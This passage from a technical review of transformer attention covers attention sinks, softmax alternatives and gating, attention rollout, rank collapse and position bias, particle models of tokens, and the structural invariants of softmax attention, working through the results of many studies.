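For the start marker's own row, the divisor is 1. The query and key matrices can make the score 1 when the querying token is the trigger and the other token is not the start marker, and 0 otherwise. At the trigger, each of the j − 1 tokens after the start marker receives a weight of 1/(j − 1), which gives exactly the required average. At every other position, the weights and output are zero. When trained on sequences of 16 tokens, softmax models developed sinks and ReLU models did not.

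These theorems don't establish how much of the attention in ordinary language models they explain. They show that softmax requires a sink if a head must output almost exactly zero on most inputs and average content on others, but not that language models need many such heads, let alone that 99% of LLaMA3-8B's heads should have sinks. The multi-layer theorem covers stacked attention layers without residual connections, feed-forward networks or multiple heads, although some of the experiments include residual connections and several heads. In a real model, another component could cancel a head's unwanted output. The threshold η is also unspecified, so nobody can check whether a given model is accurate enough for the theorem to apply.

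### Sinks as a guard against over-mixing

Attention averages token vectors, and doing this repeatedly tends to make them alike. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit this over-mixing. They derived a bound on how much a small change to one token's input can affect another token's final vector. The bound adds up the products of the attention weights along every path between the two tokens through the layers. If two heads in successive layers put 80% of their attention on the first token, a path that passes between other tokens through both heads has a weight of at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

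Longer texts and larger models allow more mixing, so Barbero and colleagues predicted that both would have stronger sinks. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common with length, although the final losses were similar. In Meta's LLaMA 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token an average of at least 80% of their attention rose with size:

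| Model | Layers | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 32 | 46% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 80 | 73% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 126 | 78% |

Gu and colleagues compared five model families at the looser threshold of 0.3 and found that the share of heads passing it rose with model size only in Pythia. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because in some families nearly all heads already pass this threshold.

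Barbero and colleagues also changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It spread much more when they removed the start marker. But removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. When they removed it from the input of a small model that had always seen it in training, the model's loss jumped from 2.69 to 7.56, so the wider spread in Gemma may be partly due to similar damage.

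The no-op and over-mixing accounts are largely compatible. An idle head mixes nothing, and Barbero and colleagues describe the apostrophe head as an approximate no-op. The accounts differ on what makes a good sink. To prevent mixing, the sink's value only has to be independent of the other tokens, while a no-op also requires that value to be small.

A variation on Gu and colleagues' added slot helps distinguish the no-op account from the over-mixing account. They fixed the slot's value at a constant vector instead of zero. A constant vector carries no information between tokens, whatever its length. The slot was a sink in 70% of heads when the vector had length 1, 44% at length 5 and 1.5% at length 20. At length 20, first-token sinks returned in 26% of heads. This favours the no-op account, at least in a ten-layer model. Over-mixing should matter most in much deeper models, so repeating the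 experiment in them would test that account more fairly.

### Sinks as the result of a single layer

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces sinks to the layer where massive activations first appear. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7, where the normalisation step before the feed-forward network amplifies the first token far more than the others. The first token's vector then points in nearly the same direction for every input and in every later layer, so its keys hardly vary either. Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks result from this nearly constant direction and are not an artifact of softmax.

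Other findings support the first half of this argument. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys in LLaMA3-8B are unusually short but get high scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries. When the input is a single repeated token, all positions in LLaMA models have the same vector and the same massive activations, and no head has a sink on the first token.

Shi and colleagues then tried to reduce this rigidity. In layers after layer 7, they set some entries of the first token's vector to zero before attention, starting with those that the normalisation step amplifies most. With 10% of entries zeroed, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.9. With all entries zeroed, it fell to 37.9. They take this as evidence that sinks are useful and that weakening them is better than removing them.

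The collapse at full masking has a simpler explanation. Zeroing the whole vector makes the first token's key and value zero, so the token gets an attention score of 0 and adds nothing to a head's output. Making this change to a trained model disrupts heads that have learned to rely on the sink. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with full masking in place, the average recovered to 62.2.

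Their measurements are compatible with the no-op account, and so is the LLaMA3 8B ablation, in which removing one write to the first token eliminated the sinks. Both concern how a trained model draws attention to its first token, while the no-op account concerns why training favours this. Only the claim that softmax is not responsible conflicts with the no-op account. Researchers can test that claim by changing the sum-to-one rule while keeping the rest of the architecture, or by keeping softmax while suppressing the massive activations.

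Gu and colleagues tested the sum-to-one rule using sigmoid attention, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 separately. When they divided these weights by their total, so that each row still summed to one, 30% of heads had sinks. Without the division, 0.4% had sinks, and the massive activations disappeared. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a modification called V-scale, which suppressed massive activations by weakening the training signal passing through the values, but the sinks persisted. Together, these results suggest that the sum-to-one rule causes sinks and that massive activations are one way a model can form them.

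*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) combines the accounts. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Later tokens output averages, which vary less. According to the paper, this difference in variance activates a few neurons, which produce the massive activation that causes the sink. The sum-to-one rule is part of the cause here too, because it makes each attention output a weighted average.

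### Replacing the sum-to-one rule

Each alternative to softmax is a structural constraint on the attention pattern. In this table, s_j is the scaled score of token j, Σ is the sum of e^s over all visible tokens, and i is the position of the querying token.

| Rule | Weight on token j | Row total |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | e^(s_j)/Σ | exactly 1 |
| Added constant | e^(s_j)/(1 + Σ) | between 0 and 1 |
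| Learned sink bias | e^(s_j)/(c + Σ), with c learned for each head | between 0 and 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−s_j)) | between 0 and i |
| ReLU | max(0, s_j)/(i − 1) | any number from 0 up |

Ran-Milo's one-layer theorem also applies to other rules, as long as row totals stay above some fixed positive number and adding a token never raises another token's weight. It therefore covers sigmoid attention with the division, but none of the alternatives in the table, because their row totals can approach or reach zero.

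Adding 1 to the softmax denominator has the same effect as adding a token with a score of 0 and a value of zero. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) writes this token explicitly as a "null state" and notes that the real tokens keep the same weights relative to one another. If ten tokens all score −5, ordinary softmax gives each of them 0.1. With the added constant, their weights sum to about 0.06, and the null state receives the rest.

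Kaul and colleagues trained two GPT-2-style models that differed only in this constant. The constant reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%. In their main runs at 130 million parameters, perplexity (e raised to the average loss, so lower is better) was 22.7 with the constant and 22.9 without it. Large activations shrank but did not disappear, and they attribute the remainder to the Adam optimiser. They then combined the constant with a modified optimiser in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Storing that model's weights in 4 bits to save memory raised its perplexity by about 0.3, compared with an increase of more than 3,500 for the standard model.

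**Learned sink bias.** A fixed constant of 1 becomes small compared with Σ in long texts. With 1,000 equally scored tokens, each score would have to be about −10.4 for the null state to receive 97% of the weight. A learned constant lets each head set its own default. Su and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash both use one. Gu and colleagues ran the closest controlled test. Their zero-value slot, which works like a constant that also depends on the query, did not increase the loss. A learned bias doesn't guarantee that visible sinks disappear, since first-token sinks still appear and disappear from layer to layer in GPT-OSS.

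**Sigmoid and ReLU.** In Gu and colleagues' small models, sigmoid attention without dividing the weights by their sum had a slightly lower loss than softmax (3.70 against 3.73). At 1 billion parameters, it reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45% to 2.5%, but its loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07). *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* cites earlier studies in which softmax generally trained more stably and performed better, and recommends keeping softmax and normalising each head's output instead.

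ReLU-style rules have a similar problem with scale. Softpick is a rectified version of softmax that can give every token a weight of zero. Su and colleagues report that it eliminated sinks in models with 340 million parameters. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) reports that Softpick comes close to softmax in small models but falls behind in larger ones, which its inventors attribute to heads that die during training. Sigmoid and ReLU attention are still used mostly in research models.

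### Gates on a head's output

A gate leaves the softmax alone and scales down the head's output afterwards:

gated output = (AV) ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

Here X holds the tokens' normalised residual streams, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The rows of A still sum to one, but a gate near zero brings the output close to zero, whatever the attention pattern.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared about 30 variants, mostly in a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. They measured activations by taking the largest value in each layer and averaging these values across layers.

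| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each output entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gates on the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
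| Output gates restricted to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The most informative variant restricts the gates to between 0.5 and 1, so they can adjust the output but cannot switch it off. The sink remains almost intact, as the no-op account predicts. Gates on the values remove most of the massive activations but leave much of the sink, which is further evidence against the single-layer account. A value gate depends on the token being read, so it cannot silence a head for one query and leave it active for another.

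Removing sinks explains only part of the improvement in perplexity. The restricted gates achieve nearly half of the improvement with the sink still in place, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the extra nonlinearity between the value and output matrices. The entry-by-entry gates also add 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through extra heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. In 1.7-billion-parameter models of equal total size, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, gating lowered perplexity by less, from 6.180 to 6.130.

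Gates helped more with texts far beyond the training length. Qiu and colleagues took models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and adjusted their position encoding to extend their range to 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, while the ungated model scored 31.7. Before the extension, the two models had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 with gates and 79.5 without).

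Researchers do not yet know how output gates suppress sinks during training (*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, 2026). In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce this suppression in models of about a million parameters, but changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Results from models this small are weak evidence about large ones, but this result fits the view that sinks depend on what training requires heads to do.

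Large released models already use gates. Su and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 as examples. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and a more efficient mechanism without softmax in the other 69. Rizwan and colleagues note that Kimi K3's technical report gives benchmark scores for texts of up to a million tokens but no measurements of attention sinks.

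## What layers of attention do when combined

From the second layer on, an attention pattern doesn't show where information originally came from, because the tokens being attended to already contain information from other tokens. Suppose "cat" attends only to "The" in layer 1, and "sat" attends only to "cat" in layer 2. The layer 2 pattern has no weight on "The", but "sat" still receives some information from "The" through "cat". To trace information back to the input, we have to combine the patterns from all the layers.

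### Attention rollout

The usual method is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced. It treats each attention weight as the share of information that passes along one connection. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the share that travels the whole path, and adding up all the paths between an input token and a final position gives the total. Matrix multiplication does both steps at once:

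rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Here A₁ is the first layer's pattern, averaged over its heads, and A_L is the last layer's. A product of row-stochastic matrices is row-stochastic, so the weights in each row of the rollout sum to 1 across the input tokens.

For example, take three tokens that attend evenly to everything they can see. The pattern has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With two such layers, the last token's row is:

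1/3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1/3 × (1/2, 1/2, 0) + 1/3 × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (0.61, 0.28, 0.11)

Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens in every layer. The last token gives the first a third of its attention in each layer, but when two layers are combined, that share rises to 61%. This happens because all three tokens attend to the first token, while only the last token attends to the last. After ten layers, the first token's share is 99.8%.

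This calculation leaves out the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward. Abnar and Zuidema account for it by adding the identity matrix I, in which every token attends only to itself, and halving the sum so that the rows still total 1:

R = ½I + ½A

The rows of R are (1, 0, 0), (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). After two layers, the last token's row is (0.32, 0.24, 0.44). The middle token now has the smallest share, so the profile is already U-shaped.

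Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model without a causal mask that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. But the correlation was almost as high (0.69) for the raw weights of the first layer, where each token's vector does not yet contain information from other tokens. Neither method worked in a version of BERT fine-tuned to classify sentiment, where the correlation with a different, gradient-based measure of importance was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

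They also warned that rollout is biased towards the first tokens in a model with a causal mask. Later work studied this bias in its own right.

### Why repeated averaging makes tokens alike

Extreme over-mixing leaves all the tokens with nearly the same vector. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that this collapse happens extremely fast in a network with only attention layers and no residual connections or feed-forward networks.

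They measured how different the tokens are by subtracting the best-fitting common vector from all of them and taking the size of what remains. Call this the spread. For one head per layer, they proved that:

spread after L layers ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) × (initial spread)^(3^L)

The constant c grows with the size of the learned matrices and shrinks with the length of the queries. If c is 1 and the initial spread is 0.1, the bound is 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three.

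Each layer roughly cubes the spread between token vectors because similar tokens also have similar attention patterns. An attention score is a product of two token vectors, and adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax output. The remaining differences between rows are proportional to the square of the spread. Each row then averages vectors that themselves differ only by the spread, so the outputs differ by about its cube. If the attention weights were fixed, each layer would shrink the spread only by a roughly constant factor.

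The guarantee holds only when the learned matrices are small and the tokens start out fairly alike, but Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside these limits in experiments. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) derives a similar bound for attention patterns whose columns also sum to one.

Residual connections are the main reason that tokens in real transformers don't all become alike. Dong and colleagues wrote the network's output as a sum over paths, where each path either goes through one head in a layer or bypasses the layer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 144 paths go through exactly one head. One other path bypasses every layer and leaves the input unchanged. Short paths do little averaging across tokens, so they keep the tokens distinct.

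However, Dong and colleagues proved only that some settings of the weights preserve the spread. Their simplest example sets all the value matrices to zero, which switches attention off. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that residual connections prevent an exact collapse for generic weights. The vectors can still become almost identical, since a matrix can have full rank even if its rows differ only slightly. The paper also cites a proof that residual connections avoid the harmful effects only when combined with large weights.

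Feed-forward networks slow the collapse because they can amplify small differences between tokens. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues showed in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) that normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, can keep tokens apart indefinitely with some value matrices, though with others they still collapse. Dong and colleagues had thought that normalisation played no role.

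### Causal masks and the pull of the first token

The 2021 proof requires every token to attend to every other, so it doesn't cover causal language models. The 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues extends the result to any mask in which at least one token can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. If the furthest token is r steps away, then after t layers:

spread ≤ C(1 − ε^r)^(t/r)

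Here ε is a lower limit on the weight of any permitted connection, and C is a constant. This decline is exponential, not doubly exponential as in the 2021 result. With a causal mask, r is 1, because every token can attend to the first one directly. If each token in a 1,000-token text can instead attend only to itself and the previous 100, the first token needs ten layers to reach the last one, so the bound shrinks much more slowly.

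*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a second paper with the same first author, proves that without residual connections, every row of the rollout converges to (1, 0, 0, …), so the other tokens come to resemble the first. The first token attends only to itself, so weight that reaches it stays there. Every other token passes some weight to it in each layer, because softmax never gives a permitted token exactly zero. A sliding window only delays this convergence. If the first K tokens form a prefix that all tokens can see, the weight converges to those K tokens instead of the first alone.

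This also explains the rank collapse. If every row of the rollout is (1, 0, 0), each token's output is the first token's vector multiplied by the same value matrices, so all the outputs are identical. This happens even when no head gives the first token extra weight, as the example with even attention showed. It is therefore distinct from attention sinks, though sinks would speed it up.

Later tokens keep some influence in trained models with dozens of layers, and the 2025 paper left this mismatch as an open problem.

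### How the residual path changes the result

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, resolved it by letting the strength of attention vary between layers. They replace the fixed half with a mixing strength λ between 0 and 1:

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

If the total mixing strength, λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …, grows without limit as layers are added, the rollout collapses and all the weight ends up on the first token. If the total stays finite, every token keeps some weight on itself.

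The three-token example shows both cases. This table gives the last token's row under three choices of λ:

| Layers | λ = 1 (attention only) | λ = 1/2 in every layer | λ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.17, 0.17, 0.67) | (0.17, 0.17, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.28, 0.11) | (0.32, 0.24, 0.44) | (0.24, 0.20, 0.56) |
| 10 | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.31, 0.22, 0.47) |

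When λ is fixed at 0.5, the U-shape is temporary and the total mixing strength grows by 0.5 per layer. In the last column, the total never exceeds 1, and the profile barely changes after ten layers. The rollout still collapses if λ shrinks too slowly. For example, if λ falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit and the rollout collapses, though more slowly than with a fixed λ.

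The theorem assumes that the query and key matrices stay bounded, that the value matrices don't keep enlarging the vectors, and that any positional bonus or penalty has a limited range. Together, these assumptions keep every permitted attention weight at or above a fixed ε.

That guarantee can be extremely weak. In the proof, ε is 1/(n × e^M), where n is the number of tokens and M is the largest possible difference between two scores in a row. With 1,000 tokens and a difference of 10, ε is about 0.00000005. The theorem then guarantees only that the weight outside the first token halves by the time the total mixing strength reaches about 15 million. So it gives the direction of the drift in very deep networks, but little information about its speed in a model with 80 layers.

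For networks of ordinary depth, Herasimchyk and colleagues identify three forces:

- The causal mask moves weight towards the first tokens with every added layer.
- A stronger residual path (a smaller λ) keeps more weight on recent tokens.
- A position encoding that favours nearby tokens also shifts weight towards recent ones.

The proofs of these three effects assume that attention moves steadily rightwards along the text, meaning that for any cut-off point, an earlier token gives at least as much weight to the tokens before the cut-off as a later token does. Individual heads can break this rule, for instance when a late token attends strongly to a name near the beginning. But the theory concerns patterns averaged over heads and texts, and in the models tested, at most 0.42% of comparisons broke the rule, by tiny amounts.

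The three forces often produce a U-shape, but not always. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the third token gives 98% of its attention to the second, which gives 99% to itself. At a total mixing strength of 2, a continuous version of the rollout gives the third token a row of about (0.02, 0.84, 0.14), which peaks in the middle.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reached the U-shape independently, using even attention and a constant λ, as in the second column of the table. Its title refers to the finding that language models use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at either end. Neither paper shows that the U-shape in rollout causes this difference, and Herasimchyk and colleagues explicitly leave the link to future work.

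### How well the theory fits pretrained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with ten pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, using three collections of text. To estimate λ for each layer, they used the lengths of the old stream, the attention output and their sum:

λ = (length of sum + length of attention output − length of old stream) / (2 × length of sum)

If the old stream has length 4 and the attention output has length 3 at a right angle to it, the sum has length 5 and λ is (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4.

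Half of the models use ALiBi, a position encoding that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score. For these, the researchers set the content part of every score to zero, so the predicted pattern depended only on the mask and the distance penalty. Doing the same for the models with rotary embeddings would have removed the position signal too, so for those they used average contributions measured after the value and output matrices.

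The target was the average influence of each input position on the predicted next token, measured with gradients. Each prediction's score was the average distance its weight would have to move to match this target, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the mean distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed half and 0.09 with the measured λ. Measuring influence by blanking out tokens instead gave much the same result.

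All three versions used the same attention patterns, so the improvement comes from λ alone, but its size depends considerably on how λ is measured. A simpler formula, the attention output's length divided by the sum of the two lengths, raised the mean distance on one text collection from 0.10 to 0.24, and for Qwen2.5 72B from 0.12 to 0.48. On 2,048-token texts, fixing λ at one half worked nearly as well as measuring it for two of the smaller ALiBi models (0.15 against 0.14 for BLOOM 7B).

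Herasimchyk and colleagues ran a stronger test of the theory by multiplying every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and comparing the predicted effects with the measured ones. The theory correctly predicted whether the influence of the first 26 and the last 26 tokens would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. It usually overestimated the size of the change. When attention outputs in MPT 7B were multiplied by 0.8, the predicted gain in influence for the last 26 tokens was 8.9 percentage points, but the measured gain was 1.6. The theory keeps the attention patterns fixed, while in the real model they change along with the streams.

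### What rollout leaves out

These results concern averages over many texts. Rollout is much less reliable as an explanation of how a model handled a particular text. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes it as a measure of propagation through attention, not of how the token vectors change. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) similarly says that rollout reveals internal routing but doesn't measure a token's influence on the prediction.

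Standard rollout ignores value vectors, so it counts nearly all the attention of an idle head as influence from the first token. With many such heads, the first token's share becomes far too large. Rollout also cannot represent cancellation. If one head adds a vector and another subtracts it, their combined effect is zero, but rollout counts both as positive influence.

Averaging over heads loses information about which heads work together in circuits. Multiplying the averages of two layers with 12 heads each gives the same result as averaging the products of all 144 pairs of heads. But an induction head depends on the output of a particular earlier head, one that attends to the previous token. This pair counts for 1/144 of the rollout, the same as a pair in which the second head uses none of the first one's output. The path sum of Dong and colleagues keeps these differences because each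 path has its own product of value and output matrices.

Rollout ignores feed-forward networks, which can amplify or erase the information attention adds. They also affect attention in later layers. In LLaMA3 8B, for example, the output of a single feed-forward network creates the attention sinks throughout the model.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

A different line of research follows the token vectors themselves. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as interacting particles and the layers as steps in time. In a common version of this model, normalisation gives every vector length 1, so the tokens are points on a sphere. Each layer moves a token a little towards a weighted average of all the tokens:

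new xᵢ = normalise(xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ), where wᵢⱼ is proportional to e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

The number β sets how sharply attention focuses on similar tokens. Since similar tokens attract each other most, they gather in clusters, and the clusters slowly merge. In *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025) proved that, under several types of normalisation, tokens with random starting positions end up at a single point with probability 1. They note that in practice, tokens often stay in several clusters for a long time before merging into one.

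How fast the tokens converge depends on where the model normalises. The original transformer normalises the stream after each layer, and its tokens converge exponentially fast. Most current models normalise only the input to each layer, so the stream keeps growing and each new update changes its direction less. The similarity between tokens then eventually rises at a rate of only 1/t³, where t is depth. This matches the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues. If the stream's length grows in proportion to depth, λ falls roughly as 1/t, and the total mixing strength grows without limit but very slowly.

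The formula above has no learned matrices, because it assumes that the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2024), in *The asymptotic behavior of attention in transformers*, relaxed this assumption in several ways:

| Mask | Heads | Queries and keys | Value matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | May vary smoothly with depth, within bounds | Identity | One cluster, if all tokens start in the same hemisphere |
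| Causal | Any number | May vary with depth, within bounds | Identity | All tokens converge to the first, from almost any start |
| Causal | One | May vary with depth, within bounds | Symmetric, the same in every layer | One cluster, if all tokens start in a particular hemisphere |
| Causal | One | May vary with depth, within bounds | Symmetric, varies with depth | Tokens end up near one another, if they start in a particular hemisphere |

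The theorems allow a wide range of attention patterns because the queries and keys can be almost anything. Their main restriction is that the value matrix is the identity, which means a token always moves towards what it attends to. With minus the identity, the token would move away instead. Learned value matrices are generally not symmetric, and can pull tokens together in some directions while pushing them apart in others. The theorems also leave out feed-forward networks, so they don't show that a trained transformer must collapse if it is deep enough.

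### Trained and random weights

*Part 1*, the opening post of a 2026 LessWrong series, tested the particle theory on seven trained models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and two sizes of ALBERT. ALBERT is useful because it applies the same layer repeatedly, much as the theory does, and can run for more steps than it did in training. The post reports that tokens clustered in every model on every ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, between 87% and 97% of token pairs reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 on long texts. ALBERT-base reached nearly 100%, while the larger ALBERT stayed below about 30% even after 48 steps.

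Tokens can have high cosine similarity and still keep their differences. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because they share a large first entry, but a later layer can still tell them apart by the other two. Token vectors in trained models often share a large component like this, so these percentages probably overstate the collapse.

The theory's explanation for the clusters does not hold in the trained models. With identity matrices, the sum of e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) over all pairs of tokens can only rise with depth, because tokens only attract each other. In the trained models, the sum fell at some layer for every text and every value of β in the post. So something in these models pushes tokens apart, possibly the learned value matrices.

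It is less clear whether training causes clustering or resists it. *Part 1* found no clustering in an untrained ALBERT-base and concluded that clustering is learned. But Karagodin and colleagues found that token similarity in transformers with random weights rises much as the theory predicts. In informal experiments on GPT-2 Large and ALBERT, random weights drew tokens together faster than trained ones. Most token pairs in GPT-2 Large with random weights had a similarity above 0.9 by layer 5, while tokens in the trained model stayed further apart. In ALBERT-base with random weights, the token representations collapsed together almost at once.

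The two findings may be compatible, because a clustering algorithm looks for separate groups and can find none either when the tokens stay apart or when they all collapse to nearly the same point. The algorithm in these experiments, HDBSCAN, also counted as few as two nearby tokens as a cluster, which makes the number of clusters hard to interpret. The experiments used only about nine ordinary texts, none much longer than 500 tokens.

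The trained ALBERT-base gives the clearest hint that training resists collapse. Its token vectors kept spanning many dimensions for the 12 steps the model was trained to run, and collapsed only when it ran for more steps.

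## Which properties are fixed already, and how to state a new constraint

Claims about attention patterns differ in scope. The proof that attention-only networks collapse applies to every network that meets its assumptions, while the finding that tokens cluster in GPT-2 applies only to the models and texts tested. A proposal such as "make attention local" means little until its author specifies its scope. Softmax also already guarantees some proposed constraints.

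### Defining an invariant

A structural invariant is a property of attention patterns that holds for every input in a stated set. In full, the claim has this form:

the patterns A₁, A₂, …, A_L have property P, for every input in D and all weights in W

Here A₁ to A_L are the patterns in the model's L layers, with one matrix for each head. D might be all English texts of up to 1,000 tokens. W is the set of learned weights the claim covers, which can be anything from the weights of a single trained model to every possible setting.

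If W contains every possible setting, the mechanism guarantees the property. For example, attention rows always sum to one, so measuring their sums in a trained model tests only the code. If W contains only trained models, the property is a regularity that may not hold in the next model. Pythia 410M's sinks start at layer 5 whatever the prompt, which is a regularity with a very small W. A constraint is a property that a designer imposes by changing the architecture or the training to make models without it impossible or unlikely.

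The causal mask gives later tokens a weight of exactly zero, but most other claims need a tolerance, and small differences in wording matter. For example, "the heads in layer 5 are local" could mean that every row puts at least 90% of its weight on the nearest 50 tokens. If the 90% is only an average over rows, a tenth of the rows could put all their weight on the first token.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, define a faithful explanation of a network in similar terms. The explanation of each component must contain enough detail to rebuild that component's function to within a distance ε. The interpreter chooses the distance and the inputs on which to measure it. They argue that rebuilding every component also recovers the behaviour of the whole. This follows when ε is zero, but when ε is positive, later layers can amplify the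 errors of earlier ones, so a tolerance for each layer does not set a tolerance for the model's output.

A hard constraint is one that the architecture cannot break, like the mask. A soft constraint is one that training only rewards. Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, add one to the usual training loss. They treat each token's vector as a prediction that attention makes from the earlier tokens, plus noise. The probability of the vectors then depends on a margin, which for vectors with a single entry is:

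margin = 1 − a × variance

Here a is the product of the query and key weights, and the variance is the attention-weighted variance of the attended values. The penalty is −ln(margin). With a = 0.2, the penalty is 0.22 at a variance of 1, 2.3 at a variance of 4.5, and infinite at a variance of 5. If a is negative, the margin never reaches zero, so there is no barrier.

The penalty acts only on the training texts, and nothing in the finished model keeps the variance below 5 on a new text. In a simulation with a = 0.2, Agarwal and colleagues had to exclude 613 of 4,000 random five-token sequences that violated the margin. A soft constraint therefore produces at best a regularity, which researchers have to check like any other.

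A rule can also apply to each head separately or relate patterns in different layers, for instance by making layer 4 reuse layer 3's pattern. A per-head rule, such as making every head local, does not determine whether two layers attend to the same tokens. A cross-layer rule also has to specify which heads in one layer correspond to which in the other, since head numbering is arbitrary.

### What softmax attention guarantees

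In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every unmasked token a positive attention weight, and the weights in each row sum to one.

A head's output therefore lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For the values used earlier, (0.1, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 1), the hull is a triangle. Whatever the weights, the output for "sat" lies inside this triangle and has a length of at least about 0.1.

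Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026) call this the conservation constraint in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers*. A head cannot output zero if the convex hull of its values does not contain zero. The paper's conclusion, that a head cannot output zero unless the relevant values are zero, is slightly too strong because nonzero values can cancel.

Liu and colleagues also state that the stable rank of the outputs cannot exceed that of either the pattern or the values. Stable rank measures roughly how many directions a matrix uses, and equals the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The limit holds for ordinary rank but does not always hold for stable rank. Suppose two tokens have the values (1, 0) and (−9, 10). The first attends only to itself, and the second gives 0.9 of its attention to the first and 0.1 to itself. The outputs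 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a stable rank of 2, although the pattern and the values each have a stable rank of about 1.

Adding the same number c to every score in a row also leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and their total by e^c. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) removes this arbitrary constant by subtracting each row's mean score. The scores for "sat", 1.95, 0 and 0.69, have a mean of 0.88 and become 1.07, −0.88 and −0.19. Softmax still turns them into 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Taking the logarithms of these weights and subtracting their mean recovers the centred scores, so a pattern and its centred scores hold the same information.

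Lee counts the zero sum of every centred row among the invariants of attention, but any list of numbers sums to zero after its mean is subtracted. The real invariant is that c has no effect. Lee also squares the zero sum to derive a "bridge identity" and confirms it to six decimal places in 400 measurements, but random numbers with a mean of zero would have satisfied it equally well.

The scores also have a limited rank. Each one is a dot product of two vectors with d entries, so the square table of scores, before the mask, has a rank of at most d however long the text is. Lee puts the limit for centred scores at d + 1, because centring subtracts a matrix of rank 1. The limit is in fact still d, because subtracting a row's mean is the same as subtracting the average key k̄ from every key:

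q · kⱼ − mean of all (q · k) = q · (kⱼ − k̄)

This limit does not apply to the pattern. A causal softmax pattern has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it, so it has full rank. With 1,000 tokens, the pattern has rank 1,000 even if d is 64.

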